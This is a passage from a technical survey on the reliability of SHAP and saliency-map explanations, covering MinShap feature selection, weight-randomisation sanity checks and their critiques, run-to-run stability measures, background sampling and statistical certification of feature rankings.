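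In practice, Zheng and Raskutti draw random orders of the features, refit the model as each feature joins, and keep a feature if its smallest gain exceeds a threshold of about 2.4 standard errors (for a 5% test). They compared this with the lasso and two other methods on simulated tables of 3,000 rows and 20 features. LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without a feature and measures the loss in accuracy. GCM, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. MinShap selected the right features more accurately than all three in each of four simulations. Its selections were also fairly stable across 100 simulated tables, as measured by the average Jaccard similarity between selected sets:

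| Simulated outcome | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The lasso's results show that stthe stability of a selection does not guarantee its accuracy. In the last three simulations, the lasso selected nearly the same features every time, but its accuracy was poor in all of them. MinShap handled the conditional interactions, probably because the interacting features were correlated, so each of them predicted something by itself. In the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, where interacting features were independent, MinShap gave every feature a value of zero.

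Results on real data were mixed. For 1,599 red wines, MinShap with XGBoost selected alcohol, sulphates, total sulphur dioxide and volatile acidity in all five training folds, and the prediction error was about the same as with the features selected by the other methods. For California house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept only latitude, longitude and median income. The error was 0.346, against 0.320 for the seven features that LOCO kept (standard errors were below 0.01), so some of the features that MinShap dropped were evidently not redundant.

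MinShap is least useful when many features are redundant. On the tumour data, where the typical measurement had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, it gave all 300 features zero. This was partly due to estimation error, because the smallest of many noisy gains tends to be too low. But true duplicates would get zero even with exact calculation. If a table records weight in both kilograms and pounds, each column is redundant given the other, so both correctly get zero. Deleting every feature with a zero would remove both columns, so it is safer to remove one at a time and recalculate.

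## Scrambling a network's weights to test its explanations

Ranking features or testing coalitions makes sense only if an explanation depends on the model it describes. The watermark experiment gave some reason to doubt this for images, because an edge filter that used no model highlighted the watermark about as strongly as Gradient SHAP did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed testing for this dependence by destroying what a neural network has learned and checking whether its explanations change.

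### Random weights and random labels

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. One test replaces them with random numbers, layer by layer:

1. Explain the trained network's prediction for an image.
2. Randomise the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, and explain the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
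4. Measure how similar each new explanation is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. If the explanation barely changes in either version, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on the weights.

The other test trains a second network of the same design on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares the two networks' explanations of the same test images. Unlike the earlier use of shuffled labels, which gave p-values for the size of a feature's importance, this test compares whole explanations. If shuffling the diagnoses for a set of CT scans leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation can't reflect how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

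Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs. They ran both tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). The networks trained on shuffled labels reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared explanations by the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges.

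| Method | What it calculates | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with each pixel | Explanation changes |
| Grad-CAM | Where the last convolutional layer responds, weighted by gradients | Explanation changes |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | A gradient times the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline | Signs change, outline remains |
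| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Gradients with negative signals removed on the way back through the network | Almost none |

The methods in the last row failed. Whether those in the third row passed depended on the measure. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more stages. Results were similar for a network trained on shuffled labels. The Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients map for a real explanation, even though the network had only memorised its labels.

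A random network can outline an object because of how it processes images. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one 3 × 3 filter, which switches on or off at each position in the image. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are on. Across an evenly coloured area, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient can change with it, so even a random filter traces edges.

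### Why multiplying by the input keeps its outline

Gradient SHAP belongs with the methods in the third row. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes the calculation: pick points between a baseline and the actual input, add a little noise, take the gradient at each, multiply by the difference between input and baseline, and average. Leaving out the added noise, with K samples, baselines b and positions α between 0 and 1, this is

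$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(x_i - b_i^{(k)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b^{(k)} + \alpha_k\,(x - b^{(k)})\Big)$$

Only the gradient depends on the weights. The bracket in front of it depends on the image and the baseline, so it survives any amount of scrambling. For a linear model with a single baseline, this is the usual weight times distance. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value for Integrated Gradients, which must be a slip, since the values would then add up to only half of the change in the output.)

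Suppose 80% of an image is black and the baseline is an all-black image. The black pixels get a value of exactly zero whatever the weights are. The signed values from two linear models with unrelated weights will then have a rank correlation of about zero, but the absolute values will have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the same 80% of pixels tie for last in both. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied a fixed image by random vectors, especially for images with a lot of empty background.

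Tabular data has a version of this problem. Suppose a linear model has random weights and two input columns, income in dollars with a standard deviation of 30,000 and age in years with a standard deviation of 15. If both weights come from the same normal distribution, income will have the longer SHAP bar in all but about one scramble in 3,000. This happens because of the units, but an analyst who saw income on top before and after scrambling might conclude that SHAP ignores the model. Putting all columns on the same scale removes the problem.

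Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured the effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by calculating Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier. They randomised an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws per layer. Without the multiplier, the SSIM between the original and new maps was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer on. They name Gradient SHAP and DeepLift among the methods with the same problem. Versions of these two without the multiplier were also sensitive to the weights.

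For text, the attributions after scrambling bore little resemblance to the originals, even with the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and they summed the attributions over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancelled out in the sum. After scrambling, the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier.

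They recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplier to see how much of the pattern comes from the input. The version without it is only a diagnostic, because its values no longer add up as SHAP values must. Some of the change under random weights may also be numerical error. In the image network, scrambling probably made the gradients noisier and the averages along the path less accurate.

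### A SHAP variant on brain scans

In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran both tests on networks that identify what a person is doing or feeling from a brain scan. Their three datasets covered movements (44 people), viewing different kinds of images during a memory task (44 people), and physical pain or social rejection (58 people). For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 passes through the data, by which point the networks had memorised 76% to 95% of the labels. Accuracy on validation scans stayed near chance.

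One of the nine methods was DeepLift SHAP. DeepLift compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a neutral reference, then traces the differences back to the input. DeepLift SHAP averages this over many references, here 50 random scans, to approximate SHAP values. Thomas and colleagues measured how similar two maps were using mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one map from the other. They also tested faithfulness by blanking out the highest-scoring parts of a scan and recording how soon the network's accuracy fell to chance.

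| Method | Faithful | Sensitive to labels | Sensitive to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, input × gradient, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | No | No | No |

DeepLift SHAP was the only method to do well in all three columns, and Thomas and colleagues recommend it for studying how a network reaches its decisions. However, a "yes" for sensitivity means only that a method's maps changed more than DeepLift's did. DeepLift therefore could not have received a "yes", and a "no" doesn't mean that the maps stayed the same.

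Guided Backpropagation failed most clearly in the 2018 tests but is among the most sensitive methods here. This time the networks were much smaller, the images were three-dimensional scans and the similarity measure was different, and any of these differences could explain the change. DeepLift SHAP may look more sensitive than it is, because if it drew new reference scans for each map, some of the difference between its maps was explainer noise.

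### Why noise passes and a good explanation may not

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) first blurred the 30 patches that an explanation scored highest in each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation were much better at finding the patches that mattered than the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. The weight test ranked the methods in nearly the reverse order.

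Part of the reason lies in SSIM. For patches A and B from two explanations, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance, σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> are their variances and C is a small constant. If either map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. Binder and colleagues prove that when the patches' average values are fixed and their covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A program that ignored the network and printed random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which probably helped them in 2018.

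An accurate explanation can also stay similar after the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake's surface should score zero both before and after the randomization. Interventional SHAP values also give it zero in both cases.

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so an explanation that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

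Strong signals also tend to stay strong in networks without skip connections. Suppose a random layer receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least five times as strong as any in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most a 6% chance of matching it, compared with 25% if all the signals were equally strong. The regions that produced the strong signals will therefore usually keep dominating the explanation.

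Binder and colleagues agree that changing a model should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change. They would use the test only to decide whether randomizing the weights has any effect. They also acknowledge that blurring patches creates unnatural images, so their own comparison is an imperfect standard.

Not all papers follow this advice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism and calls the test a complementary diagnostic. But it still interprets lower similarity as stronger dependence on the weights, and uses this to rank its own methods above all the others it compares.

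### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also criticise the original test's preprocessing. The test rescaled each map by its smallest and largest values, so one extreme pixel could set the scale for the rest, and it took absolute values, which discarded the signs. They prefer to divide by the square root of the average squared value, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, and to keep the signs. They also randomise from the bottom layer up, so that no trained lower layers pass information to the random ones.

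Their "smooth" test reduces the advantage of noisy explanations:

1. Make 50 copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.
2. Explain all 50 with the trained network and average the results.
3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Compare the two averages.

Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods but barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between two methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another, so noise explained only a small part of the differences. The averaged test requires 50 explanations for every one in the original test, and adding noise makes less sense for tables with yes-or-no columns.

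Their "efficient" test doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of values in bin i:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It then randomises the whole network and calculates the relative rise in entropy from the original explanation e to the new one ê:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

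For example, suppose a model relies heavily on two of ten features, so eight attributions fall in the bin around zero and two fall in another. The entropy is 0.50. If the random network's attributions spread evenly over five bins, the entropy is 1.61 and q is about 2.2. A positive score means the explanation became more disordered, as expected when the network has lost what it learned.

The histogram records how many features have each value but not which ones. If scrambling moved all the credit from salt to coffee, q would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. Hedström and colleagues found that no method consistently ranked best and that Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. Random attributions, included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test but still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in some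 settings.

To see whether the repairs helped, they checked how reliable each test was. A good test should give the same verdict after a tiny change to the inputs or weights and a different one after a disruptive change, and a score of 1 would mean that it always did. For the pair of methods closest to SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the scores were:

| Images and network | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
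|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Only the efficient test's improvement on MNIST is clearly larger than the variation between repetitions. Every method passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend, because all the explanations changed to some degree.

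The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier with built-in explanations. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches in the new and original maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which would look like a clear failure on its own. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. Two unrelated maps with values that vary by about 20% around their average have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

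SHAP bar plots also contain only positive numbers. In the regression on pure noise, the bars from two unrelated samples of data have an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, so the same similarity between a trained and a scrambled model may mean nothing. Comparing the signed SHAP values of individual rows avoids this problem.

### What a reported pass is worth

Sarpong and Commey end their survey by proposing a ten-item reporting checklist, which they say is not an agreed standard. The items include the outcome of at least one of the two randomisation tests, the background data, the number of samples and seeds, and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. They describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

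The request is sensible, but it doesn't specify a similarity measure, whether to keep the signs, or how many times to randomise. Their table of published results marks Integrated Gradients and gradient × input as passing both tests, citing Adebayo and colleagues, but that group's findings for these methods were mixed. The table has no entries for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, so an analyst who uses either can't rely on a pass listed there.

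In their worked example for TreeSHAP, a credit-risk model passes because its attributions have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with those "under random weights". Boosted trees have splits and leaf values instead of layers of weights, and the example doesn't specify which of these to randomise, so the reported pass is vague. If only the leaf values were shuffled, features the trees never split on would keep attributions of zero. Training on shuffled labels is clearer for trees because it rebuilds the splits as well.

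The result is more informative when reported with two reference values. The first is the similarity between two runs of the explainer on the same trained model, which shows how much of the change after scrambling could be explainer noise. The second is the similarity between explanations of two different scrambled models, which shows how much agreement comes from the input and the architecture alone. If explanations of the trained and scrambled models agree no more than those of two scrambled models, the test gives no evidence that the remaining agreement reflects the learned weights.

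Exact SHAP values will almost certainly pass this test, because if scrambling changes their total, at least one value must change. A failure would more likely point to a mistake, such as an explainer that still uses the old model. The test is more informative for approximations such as Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP, which depend on how signals travel through the network.

A pass reveals much less about a particular plot. In the regression on pure noise, shuffling the labels gives ten new coefficients unrelated to the old ones. The SHAP values change completely, so SHAP passes, even though both plots show only noise. SHAP also passes on the tree fitted to lottery tickets, for the same reason.

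Passing the test can't rule out a misleading shortcut either. If a network recognises dogs by a watermark, scrambling its weights should remove the watermark's importance, so the explanation would pass even though the network relied on the wrong feature. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, warns that evaluation metrics often fail to detect such shortcuts. *AgroXAI*, a study of plant disease, randomised parts of a classifier and compared Grad-CAM++ maps on 30 images. It treats the result only as evidence that the maps depend on the model's weights, not that they locate the diseased tissue.

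Scrambling the weights is also a poor way to estimate how much a SHAP plot would change if the analyst trained the model again, because a scrambled network can't do its task. Two networks trained with different seeds may predict equally well and still have different SHAP feature rankings.

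## Measuring how much explanations change between runs

An analyst has to run the real pipeline several times to measure how much a SHAP plot changes after ordinary retraining. If everything varies at once, the results mix explainer noise with training noise, which call for different remedies. For example, a larger background sample reduces explainer noise but not training noise.

### Changing one source of randomness at a time

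The two seeds that Hwang and colleagues use, s<sub>m</sub> for training and s<sub>e</sub> for the explainer, give the first two steps below, and a third step covers the training data:

1. Train one model and choose the rows to explain. Rerun the explainer with several values of s<sub>e</sub>, so that each run draws new background rows. The differences are explainer noise.
2. Go back to a single background sample. Retrain on the same training rows with several values of s<sub>m</sub>, and explain the same test rows each time. The differences are training noise.
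3. Retrain on bootstrap resamples of the training rows, keeping the same background and test rows.

Step 3 includes some training noise even if the training seed stays the same, because the same seed can select row 17 for the first tree in both runs, but that row holds a different person's data once the rows have changed. The effect of changing the rows is therefore how much more the explanations change in step 3 than in step 2.

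A new seed may not change the model, so this is worth checking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) notes that XGBoost without row or column sampling trains the same model whatever the seed. Step 2 would then show no variation, even on data where step 3 showed a lot.

Step 2 can also be split by source of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the data, or in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used five training seeds and five explainer seeds for another type of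 explanation, and found large variation across training seeds but only minor variation across explainer seeds.

### Four ways to compare two explanations

Suppose two explainer runs on the same model give these SHAP values for one loan applicant:

| Feature | Run A | Rank in A | Run B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.060 | 1 | 0.060 | 1 |
| Income | 0.054 | 2 | 0.049 | 4 |
| Age | 0.052 | 3 | 0.048 | 5 |
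| Savings | 0.050 | 4 | 0.054 | 2 |
| Loan size | 0.048 | 5 | 0.053 | 3 |
| Years in job | 0.010 | 6 | 0.010 | 6 |

No SHAP value changes by more than 0.005, but savings and loan size replace income and age among the top three features. The size of the change therefore depends on the measure.

The distance between the two SHAP vectors uses the values and ignores the ranks:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j (\phi_j - \phi'_j)^2}$$

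Here it is 0.009, or about 8% of the length of run A's vector.

Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If d<sub>j</sub> is the difference between feature j's two ranks and M is the number of features,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four of the six features move by two places each between runs, so the squared differences in rank sum to 16 and the correlation is 0.54.

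Top-k Jaccard similarity is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. The two top-three lists share only debt, and five features appear in at least one of them, so the similarity is 0.2. For lists of three, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

Rank-biased overlap goes down both lists together. At each depth ℓ it takes A<sub>ℓ</sub>, the share of the first ℓ features that the lists have in common, and gives more weight to the top:

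$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^M A_M$$

The overlaps here are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4, 1 and 1, which give a score of 0.83 with p = 1 − 1/M, the setting Hwang and colleagues use. This score is less reassuring than it looks, because completely reversing run A's list would still score 0.51. Both lists contain the same six features, so their overlap always reaches 1 at the last position.

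The opposite can happen after retraining. If a new model doubled every value in run A, the distance would be 0.12, thirteen times as large as before, but all three ranking measures would show perfect agreement. Which model is steadier can also depend on the ranking measure. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a linear model had the steadiest full ranking, but tree ensembles had the steadiest top five. A reader who will act on the top three features therefore needs a measure of how stable those three are.

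### Five explanations of the same prediction

Hwang and colleagues applied these measures, apart from Spearman correlation, to four datasets. They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the transformer design to tables. For every test row they ran SHAP with five explainer seeds and 100 background rows per run, then compared all ten pairs of runs. These are the results for FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP and randomly chosen background rows:

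| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs of runs with different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The trained model and the prediction were the same in every pair. On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes were in second or third place, and the leading feature usually stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test borrowers. Anyone who ran SHAP once to identify a borrower's main risk factor would often have gotten a different answer with another seed.

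Small gaps between the features' SHAP values are a likely reason. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell behind, and several of the features whose values varied most had small SHAP values on average, so a slight shift could reorder them. But Hwang and colleagues didn't measure the gaps within individual explanations.

An explanation can change between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

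Checking how much explanations change between runs takes a lot of computing time. One KernelSHAP run over the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, so five runs took about five days.

### How large a change should count

Hwang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the changes were large compared with some random standard. For distances they used a Dirichlet model, which splits a fixed total of credit T among the features at random. On average, a share c of the total goes to a top group of g features, and a larger κ means less random variation. The expected squared distance between two such splits is

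$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{c^2}{g}-\frac{(1-c)^2}{M-g}\right)$$

The threshold is the smallest square root obtained when T is 0.4, the top group is a third of the features, c ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and κ ranges from 5 to 15. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the threshold is 0.125.

For rankings they used a Mallows model, which shuffles a shared central ranking:

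$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

Here d is the number of feature pairs that ranking π puts in the opposite order to the central ranking π<sub>0</sub>. With q = 0.3, each extra reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.3. The threshold is the smallest average disagreement from three simulations, each of 20,000 pairs of rankings, with q set to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

The share of comparisons over the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model when change was measured by distance, but it was 24% to 49% for FT-Transformer when change was measured by which features were in the top three. Hwang and colleagues conclude that measuring distance can give an illusion of stability.

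The loan example supports them, since its distance of 0.009 is far below 0.125. But the 0.125 threshold is much stricter than the Mallows threshold. An explanation would have to move 22% of the total credit from one feature to another to reach a distance of 0.125. The Mallows threshold is lower than the smallest possible change in a top-three list, so replacing a single feature is enough to exceed it. The 24% to 49% are therefore the shares of pairs in which the top three changed at all, and they would be the same without the Mallows model. Neither threshold comes with a false-positive rate, so checking whether a change exceeds one is not a significance test.

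### Reducing explainer noise without changing the answer

The obvious way to reduce variation between runs is to use a larger background sample. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and drew 100 new background samples at each of several sizes. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over patients, from 153 to 11. This is slightly more than the tenfold drop expected from averaging ten times as many rows.

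Rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured how consistently each quarter contained the same features across runs. With 1,000 background rows, the average Jaccard similarity from the top quarter to the bottom was 0.94, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.99. Dividing the ranking into quarters itself causes some of the dip in the middle, because each middle quarter can exchange features with two neighbours, while the top and bottom quarters have only one.

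On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows as background reduced it to practically zero. KernelSHAP could evaluate all 256 subsets of the eight Diabetes features, so no randomness remained. German Credit has 65,536 subsets, of which KernelSHAP used at most 1,024. Even with the full background, the top three features for the two neural networks on German Credit changed in 9% to 13% of pairs, which suggests that the choice of subsets also adds noise.

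In *Shaping Up SHAP* (2024), Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues focused on this second source. They sort subsets into layers. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. For 15 features, the first three layers contain 30, 210 and 910 subsets. With a budget of 1,200, KernelSHAP completes the first two layers and draws the other 960 subsets at random from the remaining layers. Their version also completes layer 3, so it draws only 50 at random.

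When the budget exactly fills whole layers, there is no random choice left and reruns on the same background are identical. For one row of a dataset on dry beans, by comparison, 20 ordinary KernelSHAP runs with a budget of 200 had a Jaccard score of 0.74. (This must be some kind of average, since different lists of four features can't produce that value in a single comparison.)

Explanations can be identical across runs and still be inaccurate. Using layer 1 alone is fast and gives the same values every time, but for a random forest trained on credit-card data, those values accounted for only 2% of the variance in the exact SHAP values, on average. The feature rankings agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

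K-Means backgrounds have a similar weakness. K-Means groups the training rows into, say, 100 clusters and replaces each cluster with its average row, with every value rounded to the nearest one in the data. KernelSHAP weights these rows by cluster size. Different seeds produce nearly the same clusters, so the explanations hardly vary.

A model's output for the average person in a cluster can differ from its average output over everyone in the cluster. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for anyone with more than three late payments, and a cluster contains nine people with no late payments and one with ten. The average is one late payment, so the cluster's representative gets no extra points. The ten people get one extra point on average, and this discrepancy is the same in every run.

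Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used the full training set as background. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with K-Means backgrounds and 6% with randomly chosen rows. Across all five types of model, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. The neural networks' figures are less certain because some of those models gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs. K-Means reduces the background to typical rows, so its SHAP values explain a prediction relative to those rows instead of the full training set. Their stability doesn't make them a better estimate of the full-background values.

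Another method, Compress Then Explain (CTE), picks 100 real rows that together resemble the whole training set. It avoids most of the discrepancy but not the noise. With FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the leading feature still differed in 32% of pairs of runs.

### Explainer noise and training noise in small and large datasets

Whether the training seed or the explainer seed changes explanations more seems to depend on the dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that the training seed generally had the larger effect on German Credit and Diabetes, with exceptions for some models, while the explainer seed had the larger effect on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit.

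Caraker and colleagues made the same comparison on measurements of 569 breast tumours. The 30 features form 435 pairs, and they called a pair unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%, that is, if more than a tenth of runs put the two features in the minority order. They first explained one neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using new background rows each time, and then explained 20 retrained networks:

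| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background sample of 200 rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| Retrained network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

The 87% probably overstates training noise. In most of the experiments, changing the training seed also changed the split into training and test rows, so the model, its data and the rows being explained all changed together. Fixing the split for XGBoost reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. A similar fall for the neural network would still leave more than half of its pairs unstable, far above the 11% from explainer noise.

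Dataset size offers a way to reconcile these results. A linear model shows how. Suppose a standardised feature has a coefficient of 0.3, the outcome's unexplained variation has a standard deviation of about 1, and the row to explain is one standard deviation above the mean, so that its SHAP value is 0.3. A background of 100 rows typically misses the true mean by 1/√100, or 0.1, which shifts the SHAP value by 0.03. Retraining on n new rows shifts the coefficient, and therefore the SHAP value, by about 1/√n:

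| Training rows | Typical change from a new background | Typical change from new training rows |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 36,000 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

More training data makes the model vary less between retrainings, but it doesn't stabilize an explainer that still uses only 100 background rows. Retraining therefore causes more of the change in the small dataset, and the explainer causes more in the large one. Changing the training seed should have a similar effect to retraining on new data when the seed determines which rows each tree sees. The effect of more data is less clear for neural networks, though Apicella and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations of equally good models became more stable as the training data grew.

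The measured variation also depends on whether runs are compared on single rows or on global importance. Hwang and colleagues ranked features for single rows, while Caraker and colleagues used global importance, which averages out much of the explainer noise. In the linear example, a background mean that is 0.1 too high lowers the SHAP values of rows above it and makes those of rows below it more negative. The changes in absolute value nearly cancel, so the feature's bar gets only about 0.5% longer. A change in the coefficient, however, changes the bar's length proportionally. Even on identical data, a bar plot would therefore make explainer noise look less important than individual explanations would.

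Hwang and colleagues' datasets also differ in subject, number of features and how common the outcome is, so the pattern across four of them is only suggestive. A more direct test would be to train models on random subsets of Give Me Some Credit, from a few hundred rows up to all 36,000 training rows, with the same explainer settings.

### Certifying a ranking against sampling error

An analyst with a single run can sometimes tell whether more sampling would change the order of the features. Shapley Sampling, an alternative to KernelSHAP, draws random subsets of features, records how much the model's output changes when a given feature is added to each one, and averages the results. The standard error of that average can be calculated from the spread of the results. Goldwasser and Hooker use these standard errors to test whether the top-ranked features belong at the top.

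Their test allows for the fact that the leading feature was chosen because it had the highest estimate. In the simplest case, where the runner-up j is the strongest rival to the leader i, the leader passes at level α if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2/n_i+s_j^2/n_j}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of a feature's recorded contributions, n is their number and z is the usual normal cut-off (1.96 for α = 0.05). In run A of the loan example, debt leads income by 0.006. If s is 0.1 for both, certifying debt as the leader takes about 2,100 samples per feature. Income leads age by only 0.002, a third as much, so certifying that order takes nine times as many.

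The ranking procedure tests the top-ranked feature against every feature below it, then the second-ranked feature against every feature below that one, and so on until a test fails. If the first K ranks pass, the probability that all K are correct is at least 1 − α. A set procedure tests every feature in the top K against every feature outside it and ignores the order within the top K.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried both procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets. They explained 30 rows from each dataset, 50 times with Shapley Sampling and 50 times with KernelSHAP, and treated the most common ranking as correct. No row exceeded the permitted error rate in any of the 60 combinations of dataset, method, procedure and α. With α = 0.05, the highest error rate for any row was 4%.

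The tests often certified few ranks. On German Credit with α = 0.05, the median explanation had one certified rank, and for more than a quarter of the rows the procedure couldn't certify even the top feature. At best, it certified the top six. A failed test shows only that the samples so far are not enough to settle the ranking, which may still be correct.

Drawing more samples until the test passes would break the guarantee, because each extra look is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two methods that avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst looks. When StableSHAP can't separate two features, it discards their samples, estimates how many it needs and draws a new set. It uses few samples on features that are clearly ahead. For one person in a census dataset, the initial 100 were enough for marital status, which led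 by a wide margin. SPRT-SHAP's stricter test is harder to pass, and in nine of ten settings it failed to certify the order of the top five features within its budget.

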